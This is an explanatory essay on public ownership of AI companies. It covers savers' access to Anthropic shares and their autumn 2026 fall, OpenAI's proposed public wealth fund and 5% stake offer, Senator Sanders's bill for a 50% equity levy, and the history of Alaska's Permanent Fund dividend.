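Even there, access did not always lead to much ownership. The company offered European savers up to 80.1 million shares, but European and Swiss savers together received 9.65 million, worth about $800 million and less than 1% of all the shares sold. Vonk points out that the official notice doesn't show whether few people applied or the banks gave them few shares.

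Many more people will own AI shares without choosing them. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that index funds and American 401(k) retirement plans could give savers a stake in Anthropic over time. An index fund buys the shares in a published list, so a worker who pays into one becomes a part-owner of the company when it joins the list. This spreads ownership well among people with pensions, but it doesn't help the many workers without pension savings.

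Foreign investors who want a large stake may also be limited by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases and can sometimes block or cap even a large minority stake. A teacher in Lagos who buys ten shares is unlikely to interest CFIUS, but a Chinese state fund that tried to buy the 20% stake Bostrom would allow almost certainly would. The purchases that matter most for his hope of calming rival states are therefore the hardest to make.

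### People outside the host country

Workers outside the United States have more reason than Americans to want AI shares as insurance. If American AI companies take over much of the world's work, Congress can tax them and spend the money at home, which could help even Americans without savings. Another country's government, such as Indonesia's, can tax what these companies sell there and what its residents earn from foreign shares, but it could not tax most of the companies' profit.

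A government can also buy shares itself, and unlike Budi, it can borrow cheaply. Suppose Indonesia borrows $1,000 on his behalf at 5% and buys the same AI shares as Sari. In a boom the shares are worth $2,700, which leaves $1,650 for Budi after the state repays $1,050. Without a boom they are worth $500, and he owes another $550 in tax to cover the rest of the debt. He ends up with $5,650 in a boom and $5,450 without one, instead of $4,000 and $6,000. His average is still $5,500, because the state also paid a fair price, but he now has the protection that Sari bought with her savings.

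This would be hard to defend in an election, because in three cases out of four the government would have lost more than half the money it invested. It also works best for the countries that need it least, because poor countries usually pay more to borrow than rich ones, so the same insurance costs them more. If Indonesia had to pay 12% interest, Budi would lose $70 on average.

Governments with savings don't need to borrow to buy AI shares. UAO counts 71 sovereign wealth funds holding $12.9 trillion in total, and says that the Gulf states' funds are turning their oil and gas income into stakes across the AI industry. This is a sensible way for an oil exporter to diversify. Its citizens gain protection on the same terms as any other buyer, and the AI companies gain a large source of funding.

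Canada set up its first federal fund of this kind, the Canada Strong Fund, in April 2026 with C$25 billion (about US$18 billion). It is meant to invest on commercial terms in energy, minerals and infrastructure. Canadians might profit if AI raises demand for electricity and metals, but the fund would tie them to AI profits much less closely than shares in AI companies would. The fund is also small relative to the AI industry. All its money would have bought about 1.2% of Anthropic at the offer price, and a 20% stake would have cost US$300 billion.

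When a state fund buys AI shares, citizens benefit only if their government pays them a dividend, spends more on services or taxes them less. Bostrom counts these funds as a way for large numbers of people to take part indirectly. That is reasonable for a state that shares its income widely, but in other states the fund may add to the rulers' power.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Anthropic's listing gave many savers their first chance to buy its shares directly. It followed a turbulent period for the AI industry and seemed like it might lift the whole sector. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes a strong first day that failed to revive investors' enthusiasm for AI companies.

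Anthropic's shares peaked at $115 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By the close on 4 December they had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

| Value of $1,000 invested in Anthropic | 24 November | 4 December |
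|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering at $83 | $987 | $1,107 |
| Bought at the first market price, $111.50 | $735 | $824 |

The buyers in the top row needed a broker who could get them shares in the offering. Everyone else had to pay the market price, and those who bought at the opening lost more than a quarter of their money within four trading days. The $32 billion paper gain had disappeared by the close on 24 November.

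Owning shares in several AI companies would have given investors little protection on the day Anthropic fell 9%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, each fell about 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Shares in one industry tend to fall together because investors make similar guesses about its future.

Bercea reports that a buyer who paid $83 for an Anthropic share received $9.70 in net tangible assets (assets such as cash and equipment, minus debts). The other $73.30 paid mainly for the hope of future profits. The company has also committed to spend about $900 billion, roughly eleven times its yearly revenue at October's pace. That may be sensible if revenue keeps growing as fast as it has, but if growth slows, the shareholders bear the loss first.

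The market price may also be a poor guide to fair value for some months. Most of the company's earlier owners can't yet sell all their shares, so the price depends on a small part of the stock and on the people most eager to own it. According to Bercea, up to 303 million more shares become available on 15 December, and up to 3 billion after the first-quarter results for 2027. Investors know these dates and can allow for them, but an inexperienced saver might not.

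None of this disproves the insurance argument. If the boom didn't come, Sari's shares also lost half their value, but she kept her wages. She would be worse off losing her job in a month like November 2026, when investors had turned against AI shares even though the technology was still improving. Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, so she would have to sell shares at that week's market price to pay the rent.

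## OpenAI's public wealth fund and the offer of a donated stake

Permission to buy AI shares does not help Budi, who has no savings. A public fund that was given shares could pay people like him without asking them to invest, but only if they lived in a country the fund covered. OpenAI proposed a fund for Americans in April 2026. It had already approached the Trump administration about giving the government a stake in the company.

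### The April 2026 proposal

The fund is one of many ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the document on 6 April and that it also calls for fast-response safety-net programmes and faster development of the electricity grid.

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes OpenAI's short description of the fund. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. It could buy diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI did not say who would provide the starting assets, only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how best to seed the fund.

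This leaves open most of what would determine how much a citizen gains. OpenAI did not suggest a size for the fund or say whether companies would give it shares, sell them or owe them as a tax. The passage contains no payout rule, and the word "could" would allow the fund to keep its returns or spend them on something else. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked for comments. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for research grants.

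OpenAI was more definite about investments, and its choice makes sense. If competition passes gains on to AI developers' customers, a fund that owned only the developers would miss those gains, but one that also owned firms like Dunmore would capture some of them. A fund that started with only donated OpenAI shares would be undiversified, and it would have to sell many of them to become the fund OpenAI described.

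"Every citizen" here means every American citizen, so Budi would have no claim on the fund.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had supplied many of these missing details five years earlier. In a 2021 essay he proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by annual taxes on companies and land. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares. Altman estimated that this distribution could reach about $13,500 per adult within a decade if company and land values roughly doubled.

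If the public kept all the shares it received from the 2.5% yearly tax that Altman once proposed, it would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company after n years, which is almost 5% after two years, 22% after ten and 40% after twenty. The single 5% donation that OpenAI discussed in 2026 therefore equals about two years of that tax. Altman's tax would also have applied to every large company, whether or not its owners agreed.

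### Talks with the Trump administration

OpenAI first took the idea of a government stake to the White House more than a year before June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The private talks therefore began well before the company published its proposal for a fund.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the public to own half of the big AI companies. His office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* quotes OpenAI's proposal as support for the principle.

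Prospect reports that Trump also planned to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". He did not explain how a transfer would work, and Stan (2026) observed in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 8 June, three days after Trump's remarks (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic*, 2026).

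Reports differ on the size of the gift. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI would donate a stake of 1% to 5% to start a public wealth fund without taxpayers' money. The Financial Times reported a figure of 5% on 2 July. Other American AI companies would put similar stakes into the same fund, and OpenAI executives suggested modelling it on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions the alternative of placing the shares in Trump accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary.

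The plan depended on the participation of other companies, which had not agreed to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants and reports that none of them had commented publicly.

Anthropic endorsed similar policies in a brief about six months before OpenAI's document, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Axios reports that Anthropic argued in a later paper for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means people receive assets in advance and earn the income from them directly, so the government has less to tax and redistribute. A company can support such accounts without offering its own stock.

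The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it paid $8.9 billion for the shares and acted under an existing law, the CHIPS Act. Axios and NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) both point out that Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could accept shares from the AI companies.

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement, and OpenAI was still private. According to The Decoder, Altman had wanted a valuation of $1 trillion before listing. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

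### What 5% would pay

At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round in March, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. Divided among 340 million Americans, this would be a one-time payment of $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. At November's valuation, the yearly payment would be $9.

| Companies that give 5% | Combined value | Fund | Per American, once | Per American, each year at a 5% payout |
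|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| OpenAI, and Anthropic at its offer price | $2.75 trillion | $137.5 billion | $404 | $20 |
| A larger group (hypothetical) | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $1,471 | $74 |
| Enough for $1,000 a year | $136 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $20,000 | $1,000 |

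Even the $9 may be too high. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that investors bought $11 billion of OpenAI's shares in November, and that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The fund's stake would be almost six times what those investors bought, so the fund could not count on selling all of it at the same price. While OpenAI is private and pays no dividend, the fund would have to find private buyers for some of its shares before it could pay anyone.

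The last row of the table shows the growth needed to match Alaska's dividend of roughly $1,000 a year. Together, the donors would have to be worth $136 trillion, about twice the value of all the stock that American households now hold outside pensions and retirement accounts. If OpenAI were the only donor, its shares would have to become 109 times as valuable. That would take about 26 years at 20% growth a year, or just under seven if the price doubled every year. Both timelines assume that the fund pays out nothing in the meantime and that new share sales don't dilute its stake.

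AI companies could hardly become that valuable without taking over a large part of the world's work, so many recipients would have lost far more than $1,000 in wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If AI eliminated 1% of that, workers would lose nearly $120 billion a year, and a 5% payout from today's OpenAI stake would replace less than 3% of the loss.

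Payments would rise in proportion to the stake, so at the 50% in Sanders's bill, every payment in the table would be ten times as large. Altman's $13,500 was higher still because his plan would have taxed land and all large companies, and would have paid out each year's receipts in full instead of a small percentage of the fund's holdings.

The money would come from OpenAI's existing owners. If the company issued new shares until the fund held 5%, every other stake would shrink by a twentieth. One of those owners is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and held 26% of it after a reorganisation in 2025, according to The Next Web. A fall from 26% to 24.7% would cost the foundation about $16 billion at November's valuation. The foundation's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, yet it would be paying for a fund that benefits only Americans. OpenAI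 could avoid this if other shareholders agreed to give up their own shares instead.

### Sharing the gains or buying goodwill

Altman justified the offer by saying that a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI. This matches the April document, in which OpenAI wrote that the company would have failed if AI ended up benefiting only a few people.

Critics suspect that the company is buying favour. The *Financial Times* (2026) said OpenAI was trying "to clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial stake in the company. By mid-2026, the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, NBC Palm Springs reports, and export controls had delayed Anthropic's models. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money by delaying a launch. Investors told Axios that the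 offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5% as a bargain price for insurance against regulation or for a ban on Chinese competitors, and that the arrangement might amount to a bribe.

The owners would not need much in return to break even. They would keep 95% of the company after the gift, so it would be enough if the government's goodwill raised OpenAI's value by 5.3%, or about $66 billion at its November valuation. Releasing several major models earlier might be worth that much, and so might a ban on cheap Chinese models. In that case the public would get the shares in exchange for weaker safety rules or higher prices.

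The planned listing is weaker evidence of a hidden motive. OpenAI first approached the White House long before it filed to list and before the disputes over its 2026 models. A company also has a good reason to make such a gift before listing, because its existing owners then bear the cost and later buyers can pay a lower price to account for it. If Anthropic gave away 5% now, part of the cost would fall on savers who bought its shares in November without expecting a donation.

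OpenAI wants other companies to join. If they all gave 5%, the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, though it would still profit from being lenient with the whole industry. If only OpenAI gave a stake, it might gain an advantage over its competitors. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud-computing network io.net, told Axios that the stake would give a single company the government's stamp of approval.

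Horowitz, a senior editor at the conservative Blaze News, sees the public stake as a bailout that its supporters call wealth creation. "Bailout" is a poor description of a donated stake, which costs taxpayers nothing at the start. But a government that had promised citizens a yearly payment from AI shares would find it harder to let the companies fail.

OpenAI could make its stated motive more believable by giving the shares to an independent trust for citizens instead of the government. It could probably do this without waiting for Congress, since its nonprofit foundation already holds shares. The trust could pay people just as much, and OpenAI would gain less influence over the officials who decide when it may release its models.

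## A levy of half the stock: the Sanders bill

OpenAI's offer would let AI companies decide how much stock to give the public, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to set the amount at half. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, which would make large AI companies issue new shares and give them to a national fund. When Sanders first announced the plan, he cited Bearer-Friend and Polcz's law article *Sharing the Algorithm* as a basis for it, according to TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai* (2026). Their proposal was milder, as they did not envision a controlling stake for the government.

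### Which companies would pay

The levy applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. The test is sales, so a company that loses money can still owe half its stock. The bill covers activities related to four kinds of business:

- data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, and other large ones with very dense power supply or liquid cooling;
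- chips, computers and network equipment for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale;
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- robots that use AI to do commercial or industrial work at least partly on their own.

The definition covers far more than OpenAI and Anthropic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell (the headline is wrong; Sanders's figure is $1,000 a year). Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The definition also doesn't exclude foreign companies. Read literally, it would cover TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, though Sanders says the levy would fall on the largest AI companies in America.

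An AI company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would own half of that part only. The separated company could not lend to other businesses, own shares in them, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them. No company in another line of business could own a stake in it, which on a literal reading would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Axios compares the split to separating online from offline business in 1998, when the two were about to merge. Google uses AI models in its search engine, and would have only 90 days to decide whether search belongs to the AI business.

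Newcomers would owe the levy once their AI sales passed the threshold. A company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its stock, so a growing start-up would have a reason to stay small. Companies often couldn't avoid the levy by moving abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States, unless it had substantial business in its new home country.

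### Half of each company or a third

Sanders's official summary of the bill sets the tax at 50% of all outstanding equity. If Dunmore, with its 100 existing shares, owed this tax, that could mean issuing 50 new shares. The fund would then own 50 of 150 shares, or only a third.

The bill rules this out by requiring the Treasury to hold 50% of all the shares immediately after the company has paid. Dunmore would therefore have to issue 100 new shares.

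| | Before the levy | 50 new shares (the looser reading) | 100 new shares (the bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Karim | 40% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Public fund | none | 33.3% | 50% |
| Value of one share | $30,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The fund receives half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. The company must issue the new shares even if its charter forbids it.

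The levy also applies to later share issues, including shares that employees receive as pay. For every share Dunmore sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund. If it raised $300,000 this way at a fair price, Ruth and Karim would lose $150,000 to the fund between them. This protects the public from the dilution that would shrink a one-time gift like OpenAI's. Buybacks would increase the fund's stake. If Dunmore bought back 20 of the 100 privately held shares, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, a 56% majority.

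### The commission and the yearly payment

Seven commissioners would manage the fund, cast its votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them in the two years before their appointment or the five years after leaving. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House for three. Sanders's office describes the candidates as coming from a bipartisan list, but when one party controls both chambers, its leaders would propose every candidate, though no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

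The fund would pay out 5% of its average value over the year, minus running costs. Because the average covers only one year, a fall in share prices would reduce the payment much sooner than if it covered several years.

The bill authorises Congress to spend the 5%, but Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, so no one is guaranteed a cheque. Congress could divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. If it spent half on services, the payment to each person would fall by half.

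The source of the cash is also unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders told reporters it would come from dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies make no profit. The fund would own half of each company, and private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund the $350 billion Sanders has in mind.

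The fund could raise cash by selling shares if the law allowed it. The bill provides that no payment shall "require the sale" of the fund's shares, which may leave the commission free to sell by choice, although Roll Call and Axios both report that the bill forbids sales. In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. That is doubtful, because a fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would own about 30% of each company after ten years instead of 50%.

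### Is the fund worth $7 trillion?

Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, bases its estimate on "current valuations" but doesn't list the companies. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies together would have to be worth $14 trillion. A 5% annual payout would then be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans.

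OpenAI and Anthropic account for only a small part of this. In June 2026 their latest valuations were $852 billion and $965 billion, so half of both companies was worth about $0.9 trillion. By early December, OpenAI's valuation was $1.25 trillion and Anthropic's share price implied about $1.66 trillion, so half of both was worth almost $1.5 trillion, still only about a fifth of Sanders's figure.

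The rest has to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and robot makers. Nvidia alone was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, so a total of $14 trillion is plausible if the AI divisions of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta make up most of the difference. But those divisions have no share price of their own, so the total depends heavily on how the companies separate AI from their other businesses.

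| Companies in the fund | Their combined value | Fund's half | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All covered companies, by Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same, if values fell 30% (hypothetical) | $9.8 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $245 billion | $721 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only, December 2026 | $2.91 trillion | $1.46 trillion | $73 billion | $214 |

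Share prices would probably fall if the bill seemed likely to pass. Dilution alone would not reduce the companies' total value, but investors might also expect lower profits under a commission with goals other than profit, or fear a second levy. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the tax would lower the valuations on which the estimate is based. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* also points to a conflict with a bill Sanders had introduced in March, which would ban data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe. A halt to construction would slow the growth that investors are paying for.

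Taxpayers would not pay for the shares. As Sanders told reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). But the fund would own half the stock, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on the yearly payment would receive less. This contradicts Sanders's press release, which claims that the companies would bear any losses and the government would not.

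Existing shareholders would pay for the fund, and Axios points out that they include public pension funds and workers with retirement accounts. On paper, most Americans would still gain more than they lost. The covered companies are worth $14 trillion, or about $41,000 per American, and the levy would put half of that, about $20,600 per person, into the fund. Anyone with less than $41,000 in AI shares would therefore lose less than their portion of the fund. Few people hold more than that, because the richest tenth of households own most of the stock.

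Foreign shareholders would lose at the same rate and receive nothing. Sari, the call-centre worker in Jakarta who put her $1,000 of savings into AI shares, would keep about $500, and the rest would go to a fund for Americans.

### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders doesn't defend the levy only as a way to help people who lose their jobs. He argues that the public already has a claim on AI because its knowledge went into making it. The bill's opening findings set out the argument in four steps:

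1. If wealth comes from a public resource, the public should get part of it.
2. AI is a public resource, because its value comes from humanity's books, art, code, research and conversations.
3. A few very rich people took this work without permission or payment.
4. The wealth AI generates must therefore benefit humanity.

The bill compares AI with oil, which pays for Alaska's dividend. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owned the world's novels and web pages. Unlike oil, knowledge also remains available to everyone else after someone uses it.

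The law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), objects that almost everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so if this justified taking half of an AI company, it would also justify taking half of a house or a refrigerator factory. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that AI models would be worthless without training on the public's data. This does distinguish AI from refrigerators, whose makers learn from physics textbooks but don't copy billions of pages into the product's design. Yet the models would be equally worthless without chips, electricity and engineers. The public has a reason to claim some share because its data was necessary, but that doesn't show the share should be half. The argument is also weaker for many of the companies the bill covers. Nvidia's chips, for example, are valuable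 because of demand for AI, but Nvidia didn't make them from the public's data.

The charge of theft raises a different problem, because theft has particular victims. Somin says that writers whose work a company copied illegally should sue for damages, and that the levy would only move the illegal profits to the government. Under the levy, a novelist would receive the same $1,030 as someone who had never published anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the companies also used everyone's conversations, faces and voices and so owe the whole public compensation, and that licence fees would bring individual creators very little. They cite a settlement, approved by a US judge in 2025, that gave victims a 23% stake in Clearview, a facial recognition company. The settlement shows that shares can compensate people for their data, but these shares went to the members of a lawsuit, as Somin would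 prefer, and Clearview had agreed to the terms.

The argument also doesn't support paying only Americans, as the bill does. If humanity's knowledge built AI, then all of humanity is owed the benefits. Divided among everyone in the world, $350 billion would come to about $43 a year each. Budi, who has no savings to buy AI shares, could have contributed as much to the training data as an American of his age, but he would get nothing. Congress has practical reasons to pay its own citizens first, since they elect it and their government collects the tax, but those reasons would apply to any American tax, regardless of how AI was built.

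### Tax or taking

The American government doesn't have to compensate people for the taxes it collects. But if a court ruled that the levy was a taking of property rather than a tax, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners a fair price, and the fund would have little or nothing left to distribute.

Somin, who wrote before Sanders released the bill's text, considers the levy an obvious taking. He argues that stock is private property, and that seizing it is a taking even if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, the government could take control of a house by demanding a tax paid in "land-use rights". He adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and that control is a large part of owning property.

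Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the breadth of the taxing power. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of the old ones and doesn't confiscate them. The bill follows this design closely, but the result for Ruth is the same as if the government had taken 30 of her 60 shares.

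They acknowledge that the hardest legal question is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable as dollars are. On one reading of the case law, a demand for fungible assets is a tax and a demand for a specific asset is a taking. No court has tested this for shares. Nvidia's shares have a public price and are easy to exchange for cash, unlike OpenAI's. The bill also makes all these shares less like money, because the commission is supposed to keep them and vote with them.

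A second challenge is that the levy may be a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with 3% of the people would have to supply 3% of the revenue. A levy on AI companies could hardly meet that requirement, since many of them are based in California, which has about 12% of the population. The bill calls the levy an excise tax, which needs no such division, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect resembles that of a property tax. In *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage see real uncertainty about how the Supreme Court would rule on wealth taxes in general.

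Bostrom counts on the Fifth Amendment to protect shareholders outside the United States if the government tries to seize an AI company. If the courts accepted a levy of half the stock as a tax, that protection would be much weaker than he assumes.

### Polls and prospects

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a law that would make AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports 69% support overall, with 82% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans. A random part of the sample saw a version that named Sanders, which had 64% support overall and 48% among Republicans. The five-point overall drop could be chance, because the margin of error was 2.8 points for the full sample and is larger for each part.

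The poll question that named Sanders, printed in Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, asked about a proposal to make AI firms "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". It did not mention pension savers' losses, government votes on company boards or the break-up of large technology companies. Another Verasight survey that month let people choose any number of AI policies from a list. A tax-and-dividend idea came first, but only 39.9% chose it (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*). It seems that many people will approve of half-ownership when a pollster suggests it but do not demand it themselves.

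Sanders introduced the bill with no cosponsors. Munis reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that the public should own part of the AI companies but that he could not support 50%. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

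## What public funds in Alaska, Norway and Sweden have done

OpenAI's executives and Senator Sanders disagree about how much stock the public should get, but both cite Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Norway's oil fund is much larger but pays no dividend to citizens. Both funds bought their shares on the market with oil money. Sweden's trade unions wanted companies to hand over new shares instead, which makes Sweden the closest precedent for a stock levy.

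### Alaska's oil fund

In 1969 Alaska earned $900 million by leasing oil land on its North Slope, which it soon spent on infrastructure and social programmes. Many residents wanted to save more of the next windfall. Voters approved the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*, a history by APFC, the state corporation that manages the fund.

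The vote amended the state constitution to require that at least 25% of Alaska's mineral royalties go into the fund. A royalty is the part of the value of extracted minerals that a company pays to the landowner, in this case the state. A later law raised the figure to 50% for leases issued after 1979. Oil taxes don't go into the fund, so it receives a smaller part of the state's total oil income than these percentages suggest.

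The Alaska Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000. By 30 June 2026 it held $91.9 billion, about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. It now depends very little on oil. In the year to June, it earned $10.1 billion on its investments and received $535 million in royalties, according to APFC (2026).

Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from spending the money paid into the fund, called the principal, unless voters approve another amendment. Investment profits go into a separate earnings reserve once the fund has realised them, for example by selling shares for more than it paid. Legislators can spend the reserve by a simple majority vote.

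In the 1980s they wrote a formula for the dividend, which Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* sets out in three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years and take 21% of the total.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it equally among the residents who qualify.

Since 21% of five years' income is about one average year's income, the formula should give residents roughly half of what the fund earns. If the fund earns $4.6 billion a year, the five-year total is $23 billion, and 21% of that is $4.83 billion. Half of this, divided among 660,000 people, is about $3,660 each, close to what the formula would have given Alaskans in 2026.

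Children receive the same amount as adults, and newcomers qualify after a year. The legislature originally planned to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

### The yearly fight over the dividend

Alaska last followed its formula for the Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) in 2015, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Myths, misconceptions and the history of the Alaska PFD formula* (2019). Oil prices had collapsed, and the state had lost much of its income as a result. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that the legislature had approved for dividends.

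A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law guaranteed the payment. The court ruled against them in 2017, finding that the 1976 amendment reserves oil money for the fund but doesn't reserve the fund's income for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it like any other spending.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
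|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | about $2,050 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | more than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | about $2,700 | $1,600 |
| 2026 | about $3,650 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

A newer law limits how much the state can take from the fund each year to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six financial years. Because of the averaging, withdrawals can keep rising after the fund loses value. APFC's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* reports that the fund lost about 7% of its value between June 2021 and June 2022, yet the amount the state withdrew rose from $3.1 billion in the 2022 financial year to $3.4 billion in the next. The limit for the 2027 financial year is $4.0 billion, which is only 4.3% of the fund's latest value because the average lags behind a growing fund.

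But the law doesn't determine how much of the withdrawal goes to residents. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and the fund now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue. That is more than the state gets from oil and gas, according to a fund statement on Business Wire. Each dollar paid in dividends therefore leaves one less for schools, roads or police, unless the state raises taxes or spends its savings.

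In 2026 the legislature considered the last of these. One version of the House budget included a dividend of about $3,800, which would have required taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. Three Republicans joined the majority to remove it, and one of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it (KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)). The House then agreed on $1,500 and the Senate on $1,000. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that negotiators settled on $1,000 plus the energy payment, and on more money for schools. Nearly 600,000 people were due to be paid from October, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), which is based on a statement from the governor's office.

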